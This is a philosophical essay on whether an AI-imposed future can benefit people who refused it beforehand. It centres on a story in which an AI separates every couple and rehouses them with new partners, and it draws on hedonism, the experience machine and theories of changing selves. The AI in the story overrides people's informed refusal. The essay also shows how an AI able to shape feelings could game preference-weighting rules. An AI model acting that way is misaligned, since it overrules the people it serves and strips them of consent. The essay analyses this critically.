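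Strict hedonists go further than the opening premise and count only pleasure. The philosopher Roger Crisp adds in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality* that on this view pleasure is good only because it is pleasant. But someone can think only experience counts without thinking only pleasure does. Richard Kraut (2024) suggests that intellectual exploration, a sense of accomplishment, and feelings of loving and being loved make a life go well, and points out that these are all experiences. On a view like this, Stephen needs more than pleasure, but he can get the rest on Mars because he will feel loved there.

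Whether the residents' experience is better depends on the alternative. Suppose we rate how good a life feels from 0 to 10. Stephen's old life was a 6, a life on Earth with Helen and without ageing would be an 8, and his life on Mars will be a 9 once he has settled in. A hedonist then prefers Mars even to the life Stephen wanted. His early misery hardly matters, because he has stopped ageing and has plenty of time to make up for it. If he loses 10 units of happiness in the first week and gains one in each week after that, he breaks even ten weeks later. But if life with Helen would have been a 9.5, the hedonist should agree with Stephen. The readers who expected to miss their friends and fathers for decades were in effect disputing these ratings.

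The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. People can have reasons to refuse what is good for them, such as Stephen's promises to Helen, or a belief that nobody may do this to billions of people. To show that Stephen was wrong to refuse, the hedonist has to add that people ought to choose whatever produces the most happiness. Classical utilitarians believe this about everybody's total happiness, but many people who find hedonism plausible as an account of their own good would not accept it.

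### The experience machine

The best-known objection to the idea that only experience matters comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks whether you would plug into a machine that could give you any experience you like. Neuropsychologists would stimulate your brain so that you thought and felt you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You would choose two years of experiences in advance, then come out briefly to choose the next two years. While in the tank, you wouldn't know you were there. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside, and Nozick sets aside the question of who would service the machines.

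In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick expects most people to refuse to plug in. He argues that we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and somebody who has floated in a tank for years isn't brave, kind, witty or loving. Such a person has no character at all, so Nozick calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". He adds that the machine would confine us to a human-made world, with no contact with anything deeper.

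In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick made the choice to enter the experience machine permanent and had "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" supply the machines. These aliens are much like the AI in Yudkowsky's story, except that they ask for people's consent first.

The thought experiment is meant to show that something besides experience is good for us, such as living in contact with reality. If only experience mattered, the argument goes, people would lose nothing by plugging in and would gain a great deal. Most people would refuse anyway, and the best explanation is that other things matter too. Lorenzo Buscicchi stresses in *The Experience Machine* (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that this is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. Most people also want to be wealthy, but it doesn't follow that there is anything wrong with someone who doesn't. The inference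 is weaker if there is a better explanation of why people refuse.

Even if Nozick is right, his argument gives Stephen little support. Crisp told the New Statesman (2025) that, on Nozick's view of the good life, "you have to be in contact with reality". The magazine's example is that most of us would prefer a real marriage, with its ups and downs, to a perfect but illusory one. But the AI is offering Stephen a nearly perfect relationship that is real. Mars is a real place, his new partner is a conscious person, and he can be brave and treat her kindly. So the hedonist could be wrong about what makes a life go well and still be right that Stephen is better off. An opponent has to name something other than happiness that Stephen has lost, and he hasn't lost contact with reality.

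### Wanting things other than happiness

Yudkowsky had argued against the hedonist premise more than a year before he wrote the story. His essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) begins with a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who expected that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he wouldn't take them. Stock replied that they would be so much more fun that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky said that in that case he would make sure never to take them.

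The essay's main argument is that to reduce all our values to happiness, a hedonist would have to show that happiness is the only thing that counts in every decision, not just that it plays some part, or even the largest part. Nearly everything people do affects how they feel, but that doesn't make the feeling their only reason. Somebody who takes a painkiller so that they can finish writing an article wants the headache to stop and also wants to finish the article. Yudkowsky adds that if hedonists are right about motivation, it is hard to see how we could care about other people for their own sake, and not just for the good feeling we get from helping them.

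Still, he can't think of anything he would value if nobody ever experienced it, and he sees no point in a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in an empty room. For him, a scientific discovery has its full value only if somebody really makes it and enjoys making it. By that standard, Stephen's new relationship might do very well, because the love is real and both partners feel it.

Some people disagree with Yudkowsky about what they want. One reader answered that they valued happiness alone, though not only their own. Another tested this by asking whether it would be good if the first reader developed dementia in five years and this made them slightly happier and nobody else unhappier. A third replied that the idea of dementia made them somewhat unhappy, but this doesn't really solve the hedonist's problem, because years of greater happiness would outweigh a little unhappiness now. A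 consistent hedonist has to welcome the dementia, and some probably would.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert makes a similar point about the machine in *Stumbling on Happiness* (2006). He questions the claim that nobody would want to be hooked up, since the world is full of people who want happiness and don't care whether they deserve it. He also doubts that anyone can answer Nozick's question properly, because they would have to imagine not knowing the very thing they are thinking about. Philosophers had mostly relied on their own reactions and their students', so several researchers asked people systematically.

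### What happens when researchers ask people

People might refuse the machine just because they already have a life outside it. Psychologists use the term status quo bias for an unreasonable preference for things as they are. In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested checking whether this bias affects answers to Nozick's question by asking people to imagine that they are already in the machine and to say whether they would leave. If people reject the machine because they value reality, they should choose reality whether they start inside the machine or outside it.

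In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and that they could now unplug. He gave three groups of 24 students different versions. When he told them nothing about their real life, 54% chose to unplug. When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 13% (three students) did. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did. In a further version, he said that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59% chose to stay.

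De Brigard concluded that people don't like to abandon the life they have been experiencing, whether it is real or virtual. He still defends this view, and in the chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he suggests that risk aversion may also play a part. Buscicchi gives the 13% as the result of reversing the question, but it comes only from the prison version, and students' wish to avoid prison can be explained without a theory of bias. The Monaco result is more interesting because those students could have had both reality and great wealth, and half of them stayed where they were.

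The samples were very small, though, and De Brigard didn't put Nozick's original question to any of his groups. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, also points out that the reversed question has the same problem as the original, except that the machine is now the status quo, so the bias favours it.

Dan Weijers tried to remove bias in both directions. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), he gave first-year students in marketing and philosophy classes one of seven versions of the scenario each. In Nozick's version, 66 of 79 students (84%) preferred reality. About a third of these 66 gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as that the machine might not work.

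Weijers then changed the scenario in three steps:

- He rewrote it to remove distractions of this kind, and the share choosing the machine rose by 16 percentage points.
- He asked about a stranger instead of the student, which added 12 points.
- He said that the stranger, Boris, had already spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, so that neither was the status quo. This added another 12 points.

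In the final version, 55% of 77 students said that Boris should choose the machine. Only the last step deals purely with the status quo. Asking about a stranger may reduce the same bias, since students have no stake in his present life, but it may also make them care less about what he loses. So status quo bias explains somewhere between 12 and 24 points of a shift of roughly 40, which is a real effect but much less than all of people's resistance to the machine.

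The 45% who still chose reality for Boris did so even though Weijers had made life in the machine far more enjoyable. That extra enjoyment also makes the majority's answer hard to interpret. As Rowland says, someone could believe that reality is good for Boris and still think that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's students may have made a similar trade-off, since far more of them chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco.

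Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and put the question to 81 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. This time 73, or 90%, said Boris should choose reality. Buscicchi objects that Rowland didn't let anyone answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

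Buscicchi makes the better objection that people in Rowland's version give up no pleasure by choosing reality. Even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose the real life, in case they are wrong. Rowland's result is therefore good evidence that few people are certain that reality is worthless, but little evidence of how much they value it.

These studies undermine the claim that almost everyone would choose reality however much happiness they would lose, but not the weaker claim that people care about reality as well as happiness. By Weijers's figures, support for reality fell from 84% to 45% once he had removed the distortions he could identify. The weaker claim is still a problem for hedonism, which holds that reality has no value in itself. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues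 that people were always weighing trade-offs rather than judging what is valuable, which would explain why their answers change so much with the details. He also regrets that the experiments offered only two options, so nobody could say they didn't know.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of people would accept a short version of Nozick's machine, but 53% would accept a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. Buscicchi thinks the pill is a different choice, because someone who takes it still sees the world as it is but may have feelings that don't fit it. If Stephen took such a pill, he would know that he had lost Helen but feel cheerful about it. Many people evidently object more to being cut off from the world than to being happy for no good reason.

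### Bias or love?

Whether people are biased towards the status quo depends partly on what they would lose by changing it. Basil Smith (2011) ran a reversed test on a broader group in two countries. When returning to reality meant starting a new life, 71% chose to stay in the machine. Smith doesn't think this is irrational. Weijers (2019) explains in *There's No Place Like Home* that, on Smith's view, people are holding on to things that really are valuable, such as the people and places they know.

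There is good evidence that relationships with real people strongly affect whether people think being happier is enough. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked 140 Americans to imagine being offered a permanent place in a much more enjoyable machine, where they would meet improved copies of their favourite people but nobody real. When asked what would be best for themselves, ignoring any effect on their family and friends, 42% said they should accept. That rose to 68% among another 101 people, who were told that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would never be in contact again.

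These results suggest that not wanting to lose Helen explains Stephen's refusal better than a general attachment to reality does. They may also explain how he could settle down later without having been wrong to refuse. Once she is on another planet and he can't reach her, he loses much less by accepting a new life. But this is no reason to think he should have agreed to her being sent away.

In 2006, Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a general check for status quo bias. Someone who thinks a change would be bad should ask whether the opposite change would also be bad. If they reject both, they need some reason to think that things are already about right. If men and women had always lived on separate planets with companions like the verthandi, and an AI offered to break up every couple and bring the sexes together on Earth, most of them would probably refuse, just as Stephen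 does.

This looks like bias if the question is which arrangement of the sexes is best, since each group prefers the one it has, but it looks much more reasonable if the question is whether to give up a particular person. A woman can refuse to swap her husband for a slightly better one without misjudging which man is better. She would be wrong to assume that nobody else could ever make her happy, but Stephen's refusal doesn't depend on that assumption.

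The experience machine concerns one person's life, whereas an AI like the one in the story chooses a future for everyone. Inglis (2021) came closer to the AI's choice in a study at a Chinese university. She described a world in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that produces constant pleasure, with no virtual world. Only 5.3% of participants agreed that this was a good future that we should try to bring about. Participants may have found it boring or disgusting, and being asked about everyone may have made them think about morality as well as wellbeing. Even so, support was strikingly low. The result counts against a future containing only pleasure, but not against Stephen's, which also has conversation, work and love.

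### One man's lost marriage

The three accounts of a good life agree on many things, such as the end of ageing, but differ on Stephen's marriage. The table uses the earlier ratings to compare three lives he might have. In the middle one, the AI leaves him on Earth but replaces Helen with a mindless imitation so good that he never notices.

| Stephen's life | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list theory |
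|---|---|---|---|
| On Mars, in love with a new partner (9) | Joint best | Worse than life with Helen, if his wish to stay married still counts | Depends on whether a new love can replace an old one |
| On Earth with an imitation of Helen (9) | Joint best | Bad in one important way: he wanted Helen, and she is gone | Bad in one important way: his partner doesn't love him |
| On Earth with Helen, neither of them ageing (8) | Slightly worse than the others | Best, by the wishes he has on the first night | Probably best, unless the extra happiness outweighs the marriage |

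Hedonists have to rate Mars and the imitation equally, since both lives feel equally good. Most people would probably find the imitation much more disturbing. The philosopher Shelly Kagan described a similar case in 1994, in which a businessman is happy because he thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they are all deceiving him for their own gain. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply to such examples that our reactions are partly moral. They suggest that we disapprove of a life that contributes nothing and mistake this for a judgment about how well it goes for the person living it. This might explain some of the unease about a man in a tank, but the businessman presumably contributes something by running a real business, and he still seems unlucky.

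Besides his wish to stay married, Stephen has wishes about Helen rather than himself, and a desire theorist may count these too. If he wants her to be happy, that wish is fulfilled if she thrives on Venus and unfulfilled if she is miserable there, even though he will never hear how she is. On a standard desire theory, her misery would make his life go worse without affecting his mood.

Whether the objective list theory supports Stephen depends on how we write the list. If the entry is "a loving relationship", the AI has replaced one with another, possibly a better one, and Stephen has lost nothing on the list. A clever enough AI could do the same with every entry, replacing his friends and his work. If the entry is "this marriage, to Helen", no other relationship can replace it. But a list that names particular people seems more like a record of what Stephen loves than a general theory of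 a good life. I doubt that an objective list can explain what is wrong with swapping people's partners unless some of the goods on it are irreplaceable.

### What could be missing when every want is met

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines that everything has gone well, so that technology can do almost anything, society is well run, and people can alter their minds and bodies as they like. He asks what they would do all day and whether their lives would still have purpose.

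Bostrom thinks people could fill their time with leisure if machines did everybody's job. The harder problem, in his view, is that much of leisure would lose its point as well. Nobody would need to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or to study if they could put the knowledge directly into their brain. Parents might find that a robot looks after their children better than they can. Many technologies in Bostrom's utopia resemble the "result machine" that Nozick imagined in 1974, which produces in the world whatever result you would have produced yourself. Nozick thought people would still object to it, because they want to live their own lives and not have a machine live them on their behalf.

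Feelings of boredom or emptiness needn't be a problem in such futures, since people could switch them off. Bostrom treats whether a life really is interesting or has a purpose as a separate question. In an online discussion of these futures, one commenter wrote that being useful was essential to their enjoyment of life, and that a world without useful human work seemed in many ways worse than sudden death. Somebody reminded them that two years earlier they had planned to have an AI reconfigure their brain so they never felt bored. That would solve the problem if the problem is a feeling, but people who want to be needed would still not be needed.

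Bostrom is fairly optimistic. People in a solved world could have enormous pleasure and take it in things that deserve it, such as beauty or understanding. They could do things for their own sake, and set themselves challenges whose rules forbid shortcuts, as mountaineers do when they climb a peak that has a cable car. They would also have purposes that come from their culture and their ties to other people. Some things count only if you do them yourself. If a machine honoured your grandmother's memory, for example, you wouldn't be the one honouring it. Bostrom is less confident about purposes on a grander scale, because there might be no important problems left that need people to solve them.

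Stephen's Mars does surprisingly well by these standards, because rebuilding science and technology will give people plenty of useful work. In this respect it might be a better place to live than a world in which the machines had stayed. Stephen's loss is closer to the last item on Bostrom's list, because nobody else, however capable, can keep his promises to Helen, and the AI has made it impossible for him to keep them.

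## Whose judgment should count, before or after

Suppose that after a year on Mars, Stephen Grass loves his new partner, thinks of the planet as home, and would turn down an offer to put everything back as it was, even though he would have refused this life beforehand. To say whether the AI did him any good, we have to decide which refusal should count.

Philosophers usually study this problem through choices people make for themselves. Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, starts from his own struggle of more than ten years over whether to adopt a child. He didn't want to lose time with his friends, but he had watched some of them become parents and come to value time with their children more, and he knew the same might happen to him.

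A man deciding whether to have a child could go by the values he would have as a parent, because a parent would be living that life. He could instead go by the values he already has, because the decision hasn't yet shaped them, or give some weight to both. Anyone judging a future that an AI creates has the same three options, except that the people who live in that future didn't choose it.

### Asking the person who lives the life

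In one of Pettigrew's examples, if Erik pays an extra £50 into his pension this month, the scheme will give him a free trip to a theme park full of terrifying rides when he is ninety. Erik would love the trip now but will probably hate it then. Liking rollercoasters today would be a silly reason to accept, because he will be ninety when he goes on the rides.

Krister Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, defends a general version of this thought. Suppose you know that if you marry you will prefer being single, and if you stay single you will prefer being married. You can't decide by asking which life you will end up preferring. Bykvist argues that your feelings about a life count only while you are leading it, so you should compare how you would feel about marriage if you were married with how you would feel about being single if you were single.

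For Stephen, this means comparing how he feels about Mars while he lives there with how he would have felt about life with Helen on Earth while living it. His opinion of one life while living the other doesn't count. If we rate his life on Mars 9 and his life with Helen 8, as before, Mars is better for him.

An ice cream case in Pettigrew's book shows why it can be a mistake to judge options by which one people prefer afterwards. One pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. Another makes you hate both, but chocolate slightly less. You can have the first pill followed by lemon sorbet, or the second followed by chocolate. Whichever you pick, you will prefer chocolate, yet you should obviously take the first pill and eat something you love. In the same way, people living in one future might wish they lived in another and still be doing very well.

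If we go by preferences in this example, chocolate is better for you whichever pill you take, but if we go by desires, the sorbet would be good for you and the chocolate bad. Bykvist warns in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that a theory risks incoherence if it uses preferences to settle what is better for us and desires to settle what is good for us. Someone who trusts the later judgment has to say whether they mean the later preferences or the later desires.

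Someone might reply that only what we want now can give us a reason to act now. The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought this view couldn't explain why reasons we will have in the future have authority today. A teenager who doesn't care about having teeth at sixty still has some reason to brush now. Yonatan Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit is only partly right about what we ordinarily believe, but agrees that future reasons sometimes have this authority.

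But Bykvist asks what would be prudent for you, not what somebody else may do to you. Even if a man is right that his wife would be happier in another city, it would be outrageous for him to move her there while she slept.

### When being glad is no reason

People often make decisions by imagining how they will look back on them. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Elizabeth Harman (2009) describes an evening when she could either work on a paper or go to a movie. She realized she would be glad the next day if she worked, and took this as a reason to work. She then imagines a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. The girl knows she would love the child and be glad he existed, so she concludes she should conceive now. Harman thinks her own reasoning was good and the girl's is bad, although the two look identical.

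Harman doesn't think the young mother's gladness is irrational. The mother can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited and still not wish that she had, because she loves this particular child. But she would also be glad if she waited and had a different child in her twenties, so her gladness can't show that she ought to conceive now. Harman still thinks that having a baby at fourteen is unreasonable, though someone might conclude from this argument that both choices are reasonable.

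Her explanation is that people tacitly rely on a false principle: if you can tell that you will reasonably prefer something later, and you won't be worse placed to judge by then, you should prefer it now. The matching principle for beliefs is plausible. If you know that tomorrow you will have good grounds for thinking a bridge is closed, you may as well believe it today, because beliefs are supposed to be true and the truth about the bridge stays the same. But what we can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom we love, and that changes. The mother has a son to love and the girl doesn't, so a preference can be reasonable for one and unreasonable for the other.

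Harman still treats later gladness as evidence that a choice was good, unless something cancels it, such as misleading evidence, love for a particular person, or being unable to identify with the person you would otherwise have become. The AI in the story can't lie, so misleading evidence may not be a problem on Mars, but the other two are. Stephen's gladness will consist largely of love for a woman who exists only because of the AI's plan. That gladness can be perfectly reasonable, but it is almost no evidence about whether the AI should have sent him there. His gladness at having stopped ageing is much better evidence, because it doesn't depend on whom he has met since. We would need to ask residents whether they are glad and what they are glad about.

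How strongly people feel afterwards doesn't help much in deciding whether their judgment should count. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary decides against having one, she will be mildly glad that she was sensible. If she has the child, she will find the thought of his not existing unbearable, and so she will be gladder about the worse choice than she would have been about the better one.

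Pettigrew goes further than Harman and thinks "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning is always mistaken, because it compares both options from the standpoint of someone who has already taken one of them. Someone who reads a bleak novel might be glad they didn't pick the cheerful one, even though the bleak one left them miserable. Had they read the cheerful one, they would have been glad of that too, and in much better spirits. On his view, what matters is how much they would value each book after reading it. This is close to Bykvist's comparison, so someone can reject that reasoning and still believe that the later judgment should decide.

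### The judgment that the change didn't produce

An AI that creates a future also shapes what its residents think of it, so their approval is weak evidence that the future is good. The main argument for trusting people's earlier judgment is that the AI's plan did not shape it.

The same worry arises over nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forbidding the others, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out. One test of whether a nudge is legitimate is whether people approve of it afterwards. Pettigrew discusses an objection to this test that the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised in 2019. If a nudge leads someone into an experience that changes their values, they may approve of the nudge only because their values have changed.

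Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), supports giving the earlier judgment considerable authority. In Pettigrew's retelling, Pyotr, a young socialist count who expects to inherit vast estates, signs a document that will give the land to the peasants when his father dies, and arranges that only his wife, Anna, can cancel it. He has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, so he makes Anna promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later, Pyotr has become thoroughly bourgeois, and when his father dies he asks her to cancel the document. Parfit thinks she should refuse.

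This is puzzling, because you can normally release someone from a promise they made to you. Parfit's explanation is that the older Pyotr is, in one ethically important sense, a different person from the young socialist, and so can't release Anna from a promise she made to somebody else. On this view, what matters is the degree to which shared memories, beliefs and values connect two selves. Parfit had already argued in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) that different views about personal identity support different moral claims.

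If the contented settler on Mars is in this sense a different person from Helen's husband, he can't forgive the AI on the husband's behalf. But the less the two men have in common, the less right the husband has to decide how the settler should live.

Our sympathy for the young count may also have little to do with which of his judgments came first. Suppose a greedy young count makes his wife promise never to let him give any land away, then grows generous with age. Few people would want her to keep the promise. So Parfit's example may only show that we side with whichever judgment seems morally better. Stephen's case is easier in this respect, because he is refusing to let someone else end his marriage, not keeping land from anyone.

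Once the change is over, Stephen's refusal is in the past, and past desires often seem to stop giving us reasons to act. When Parfit was young, he most wanted to be a poet. He later lost the desire and wondered whether it still gave him any reason to write poems. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what you wanted ten years ago.

But Parfit adds that his desire to be a poet wasn't conditional on its own persistence, meaning that he wanted to be one even if he later stopped wanting it. A craving for ice cream is usually conditional in this way, so nobody is let down if you lose your appetite. When Stephen married Helen, he presumably meant to be faithful even when he didn't feel like it. If so, losing the wish wouldn't fulfil it, and by being unfaithful he would fail at something he once cared about, even if he no longer minded.

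Pettigrew argues that it is at least sometimes reasonable to give past wishes some weight. His example is Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up a great deal to educate her and hoped she would go to university. If Roshni is almost undecided, she can reasonably let her grandmother's hope tip the balance. Pettigrew thinks people can owe something similar to their own past selves when they now benefit from sacrifices those selves made.

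We should also ask whether Stephen's values have really changed. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always wanted to face death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is stopping him from acting on them. Brenda, by contrast, is an atheist who converts after standing day after day in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*. When she asks for a priest after a car accident on the way home, she is acting on values she holds.

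A desperately lonely Stephen who turns to the woman beside him might be more like Bill. His feelings and behaviour would then have changed, but he would still rank loyalty to Helen higher. If he is happy within a week, as the AI predicts, he seems more likely to be like Bill than to have really converted.

The earlier judgment can also be unreliable, because people may not be able to imagine an experience well enough to judge it. Paul made this problem famous in *Transformative Experience* (2014) with the example of a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it tell you it is wonderful, but they can't explain what it is like to someone who hasn't. You also know that it would change what you care about. Your friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle the matter, because they are judging by vampire values.

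Pettigrew replies that you can still choose rationally by treating your future values as uncertain. You estimate how likely you are to end up with each set of values, then average over them. Paul has objected that someone who decides this way isn't choosing authentically. The difficulty is more basic for a mildly unfriendly outcome, because it counts as one only if people would refuse it after learning the truth, and they may be able to learn some truths only by living in that future. This is a serious problem if the Superhappies offer to alter your mind. It is less serious for Stephen, because he already knows what it is like to love someone and to lose someone, and the AI could tell him most of what he needs to know.

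### Giving weight to both

Pettigrew himself proposes treating a person as a kind of group made up of their past, present and future selves. Each self gives every outcome a utility, a number that shows how strongly that self values it. The person then chooses the option with the highest weighted average of these utilities.

His main example is Aneri, who can become either a police officer or a conservation officer. At present she values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. People's values tend to adjust to their work, so if she joins the police she will come to value conformity more and rate that life at 10. The conservation job would leave her values as they are. Suppose Aneri ignores her past and gives her present self a weight of *α* and her future self the remaining 1 − *α*. The police job then scores 3*α* + 10(1 − *α*), while the conservation job scores 5. She should join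 the police if *α* is below 5/7 (about 71%) and choose conservation if it is above.

The same method works for Stephen. We can use the earlier ratings as his values: 9 for Mars once he has settled in, 8 for Earth with Helen and no ageing, and 6 for his old life. Suppose that before the change he values life on Mars at only 2, because of everyone he would lose, and that his values for the two lives on Earth would stay the same for as long as he lived there. If *w* is the weight on his earlier judgment, Mars scores 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*), or 9 − 7*w*.

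| Weight on the earlier judgment | Mars | Earth with Helen, no ageing | His old life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 8 | 6 |
| 25% | 7.25 | 8 | 6 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 8 | 6 |
| 100% | 2 | 8 | 6 |

Mars is the best of the three outcomes for Stephen only if his earlier judgment gets less than 1/7 of the weight, or about 14%. At 25%, Mars is still better than the life the AI took from him but worse than the other life it could have given him. Above 3/7, or about 43%, Mars is worse than both. Two people could therefore agree about everything Stephen feels, before and after, but disagree about whether the AI improved his life, because they weight the two judgments differently or compare Mars with different alternatives.

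Pettigrew thinks that avoiding the dispute by weighting every self equally can lead to monstrous results. Suppose you live in an oppressive society and have one past, one present and one future self. If you fight the oppression, all three will value the result at 4. If you teach yourself to love it, your past and present selves will value the result at 2, but your future self will value it at 10. The average is 4 for fighting and about 4.7 for giving in, so with equal weights you ought to give in. More generally, someone who can change their own values may do better under this rule by lowering their standards than by improving the world.

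An AI with great influence over how people feel could exploit this on a much larger scale. Let *k* be the value Stephen places on Mars once he has settled in. Mars scores lower than life with Helen only if the weight on his later judgment is less than 6/(*k* − 2). When *k* is 9, that limit is 86%. If the AI makes Stephen love Mars so much that *k* is 50, the limit falls to 12.5%, and if *k* is 602, it falls to 1%. For any fixed weight above zero on the later judgment, a large enough *k* will make Mars score higher.

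Pettigrew would give less weight to selves whose values are further from your present ones. His character Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that by retirement he will want to keep the money for his children. It would be odd if Fernando had to give way because his older self will be *extremely* keen to keep it. On Pettigrew's view, the more extreme the older self becomes, the less he counts. But the weight has to fall quickly enough. In Stephen's case, the maximum weight we can safely put on his later valuation of Mars halves each time the gap between his two valuations doubles.

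The calculation also assumes that we can measure the values of two selves on the same scale. One suggestion is to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. Pettigrew rejects this rule because someone could then increase the value they place on a lemon ice cream just by thinking up new kinds of torture, since everything else would move up the scale. He looks for a better way to match the scales, but the numbers for Stephen can only illustrate the problem.

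Pettigrew finds very few rules that a rational person must follow in choosing weights. He discusses considerations that might help, such as gratitude to past selves and closeness to future ones, and leaves the rest to the person. In his theory, the present self always makes the decision. So if Stephen cared a great deal about his future feelings and agreed to go to Mars, the outcome would not be mildly unfriendly. If he refuses with full information, he has already taken into account that he would be happy there. An AI that repeats the calculation with different weights is overruling him on a matter that Pettigrew thinks is largely his to decide.

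### Would our ancestors have refused us?

Many Europeans in 1700 would have been horrified to learn that their descendants would divorce freely, stop going to church and let men marry men. Plenty of Europeans today are glad of all three. If a refusal beforehand were enough to show that a future is bad, much of the present would be bad. This is probably the most serious objection to relying on the earlier judgment.

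Yudkowsky gives a similar example in *Eutopia is Scary* to support his claim that even a good future would disturb us. He imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin was clever and forward-looking, so he would probably agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky thinks he would still be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Yudkowsky complains that writers try to make their utopias comforting and safe, which is one reason nobody would want to live in them.

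He had tried to do better by inventing a world in which he would be out of place. He included any arguably good idea that offended him, but never deliberately made the world worse. This world has no textbooks, and discussing science in public is rude because it would spoil the pleasure of discovery for others. To his surprise, he found it more attractive than his serious proposals, in which everything was voluntary and the exits were clearly marked. He even began to think getting rid of textbooks might be a good idea.

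Perhaps Yudkowsky discovered that some of his values were narrower than he had realized. But he also says he had to work not to let the imaginary world suck his soul out, and he suspects that a world that fits one person too well is a trap. He may instead have got used to it, as Stephen would get used to Mars.

Yudkowsky doesn't think we should pick futures because they frighten us. He calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all non sequiturs, and says that the vast majority of possible changes would be for the worse. He also excludes futures reached by evil means, so his argument doesn't justify what the AI does to Stephen.

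The economist Robin Hanson argues that fear of AI is largely fear of descendants whose values differ from ours. Values have always changed between generations, and they would keep changing if nobody ever built an AI. If AI speeds up this change, people will live to see more of it, but Hanson thinks they would have objected to much of the future even without it.

The definition already contains one reply, because it counts only informed refusals. Someone in 1700 might have opposed religious freedom because they expected unbelievers to burn in hell forever. If there is no hell, correcting that mistake might have changed their mind. They might also have accepted our world more readily if they had known how many more of their grandchildren would survive childhood. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more, relies on the hope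 that many disagreements would disappear this way.

It is unclear how many refusals would disappear if people had accurate information. People often hold on to false beliefs because their friends share them, and some work hard to avoid hearing the other side. Others would have refused the present even with perfectly accurate information. A slaveholder who learned exactly how abolition would turn out might well have opposed it, since he had a lot to lose. The people he enslaved would have answered differently, so it is misleading to say that "the past" would have refused.

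How a change comes about also matters. A devout villager who reads, argues and slowly changes their mind can say what convinced them. They also had the chance to remain unconvinced, which Stephen did not. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) distinguishes between changes of value that come from within and those that outside forces bring about, and observes that philosophers have hardly considered what such changes mean for a person's autonomy.

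The distinction isn't enough to answer the objection, though, because people have also brought about good changes by force. Ending slavery in the United States took a war, and most slaveholders never agreed to abolition. But abolition stopped slaveholders from using force on other people, whereas Stephen's marriage wasn't oppressing anybody.

Using history to show that refusals don't matter is also somewhat circular, because we think values have improved since 1700 partly because we judge by our own. If a society's values moved one step to the left or right at random in each generation, people looking back would find their parents' values close to theirs and those of more distant ancestors usually further away. On average, the squared distance would be 1 after one generation and 10 after ten. History would seem to them to have been moving towards their own values, even though every step was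 random. Moral progress could still be real, but the best evidence for it is that the change also looks good by standards people already held at the time, as when far more children survive, which our ancestors wanted too.

A change can bring real losses even when it improves things overall. Suppose the young people in a small community switch to a world language, get better jobs and are happier. Their grandchildren can't read the old poems and don't miss them. The change may well have been worth it, but the older people who mourned the language weren't mistaken, and they understood what was disappearing better than anyone who came later. An informed refusal can therefore be evidence of what would be lost in a future, even if it doesn't prove that the future is bad.

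### Later selves, children, and people made to order

When we say that Franklin would have been horrified by the twenty-first century, we are comparing his values with those of people born long after he died. The objection from moral progress and Hanson's argument are both mainly about descendants, so neither applies straightforwardly to someone who lives through the change himself, as Stephen has to on Mars.

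Stephen has the strongest claim because the AI took away a life that was already his. He had made plans and promises, and he could have said no. His later self, settled on Mars, may see things differently, but the two share a body and many memories, so it makes sense to ask the later Stephen whether he thinks the AI wronged the husband he used to be.

A child born on Mars has lost no such life. She may grow up thinking it normal that men and women live on different planets, and nobody has overruled values she used to hold. Her parents' generation can hope that she will share their values, but they have less right to insist on this than Stephen has to insist on keeping his wife. They may still have some say, since they can reasonably care what becomes of everything they built. In most futures they would die and leave the decision to their descendants, but nobody in the story ages, so the people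 who would have refused could still be there and objecting a thousand years later.

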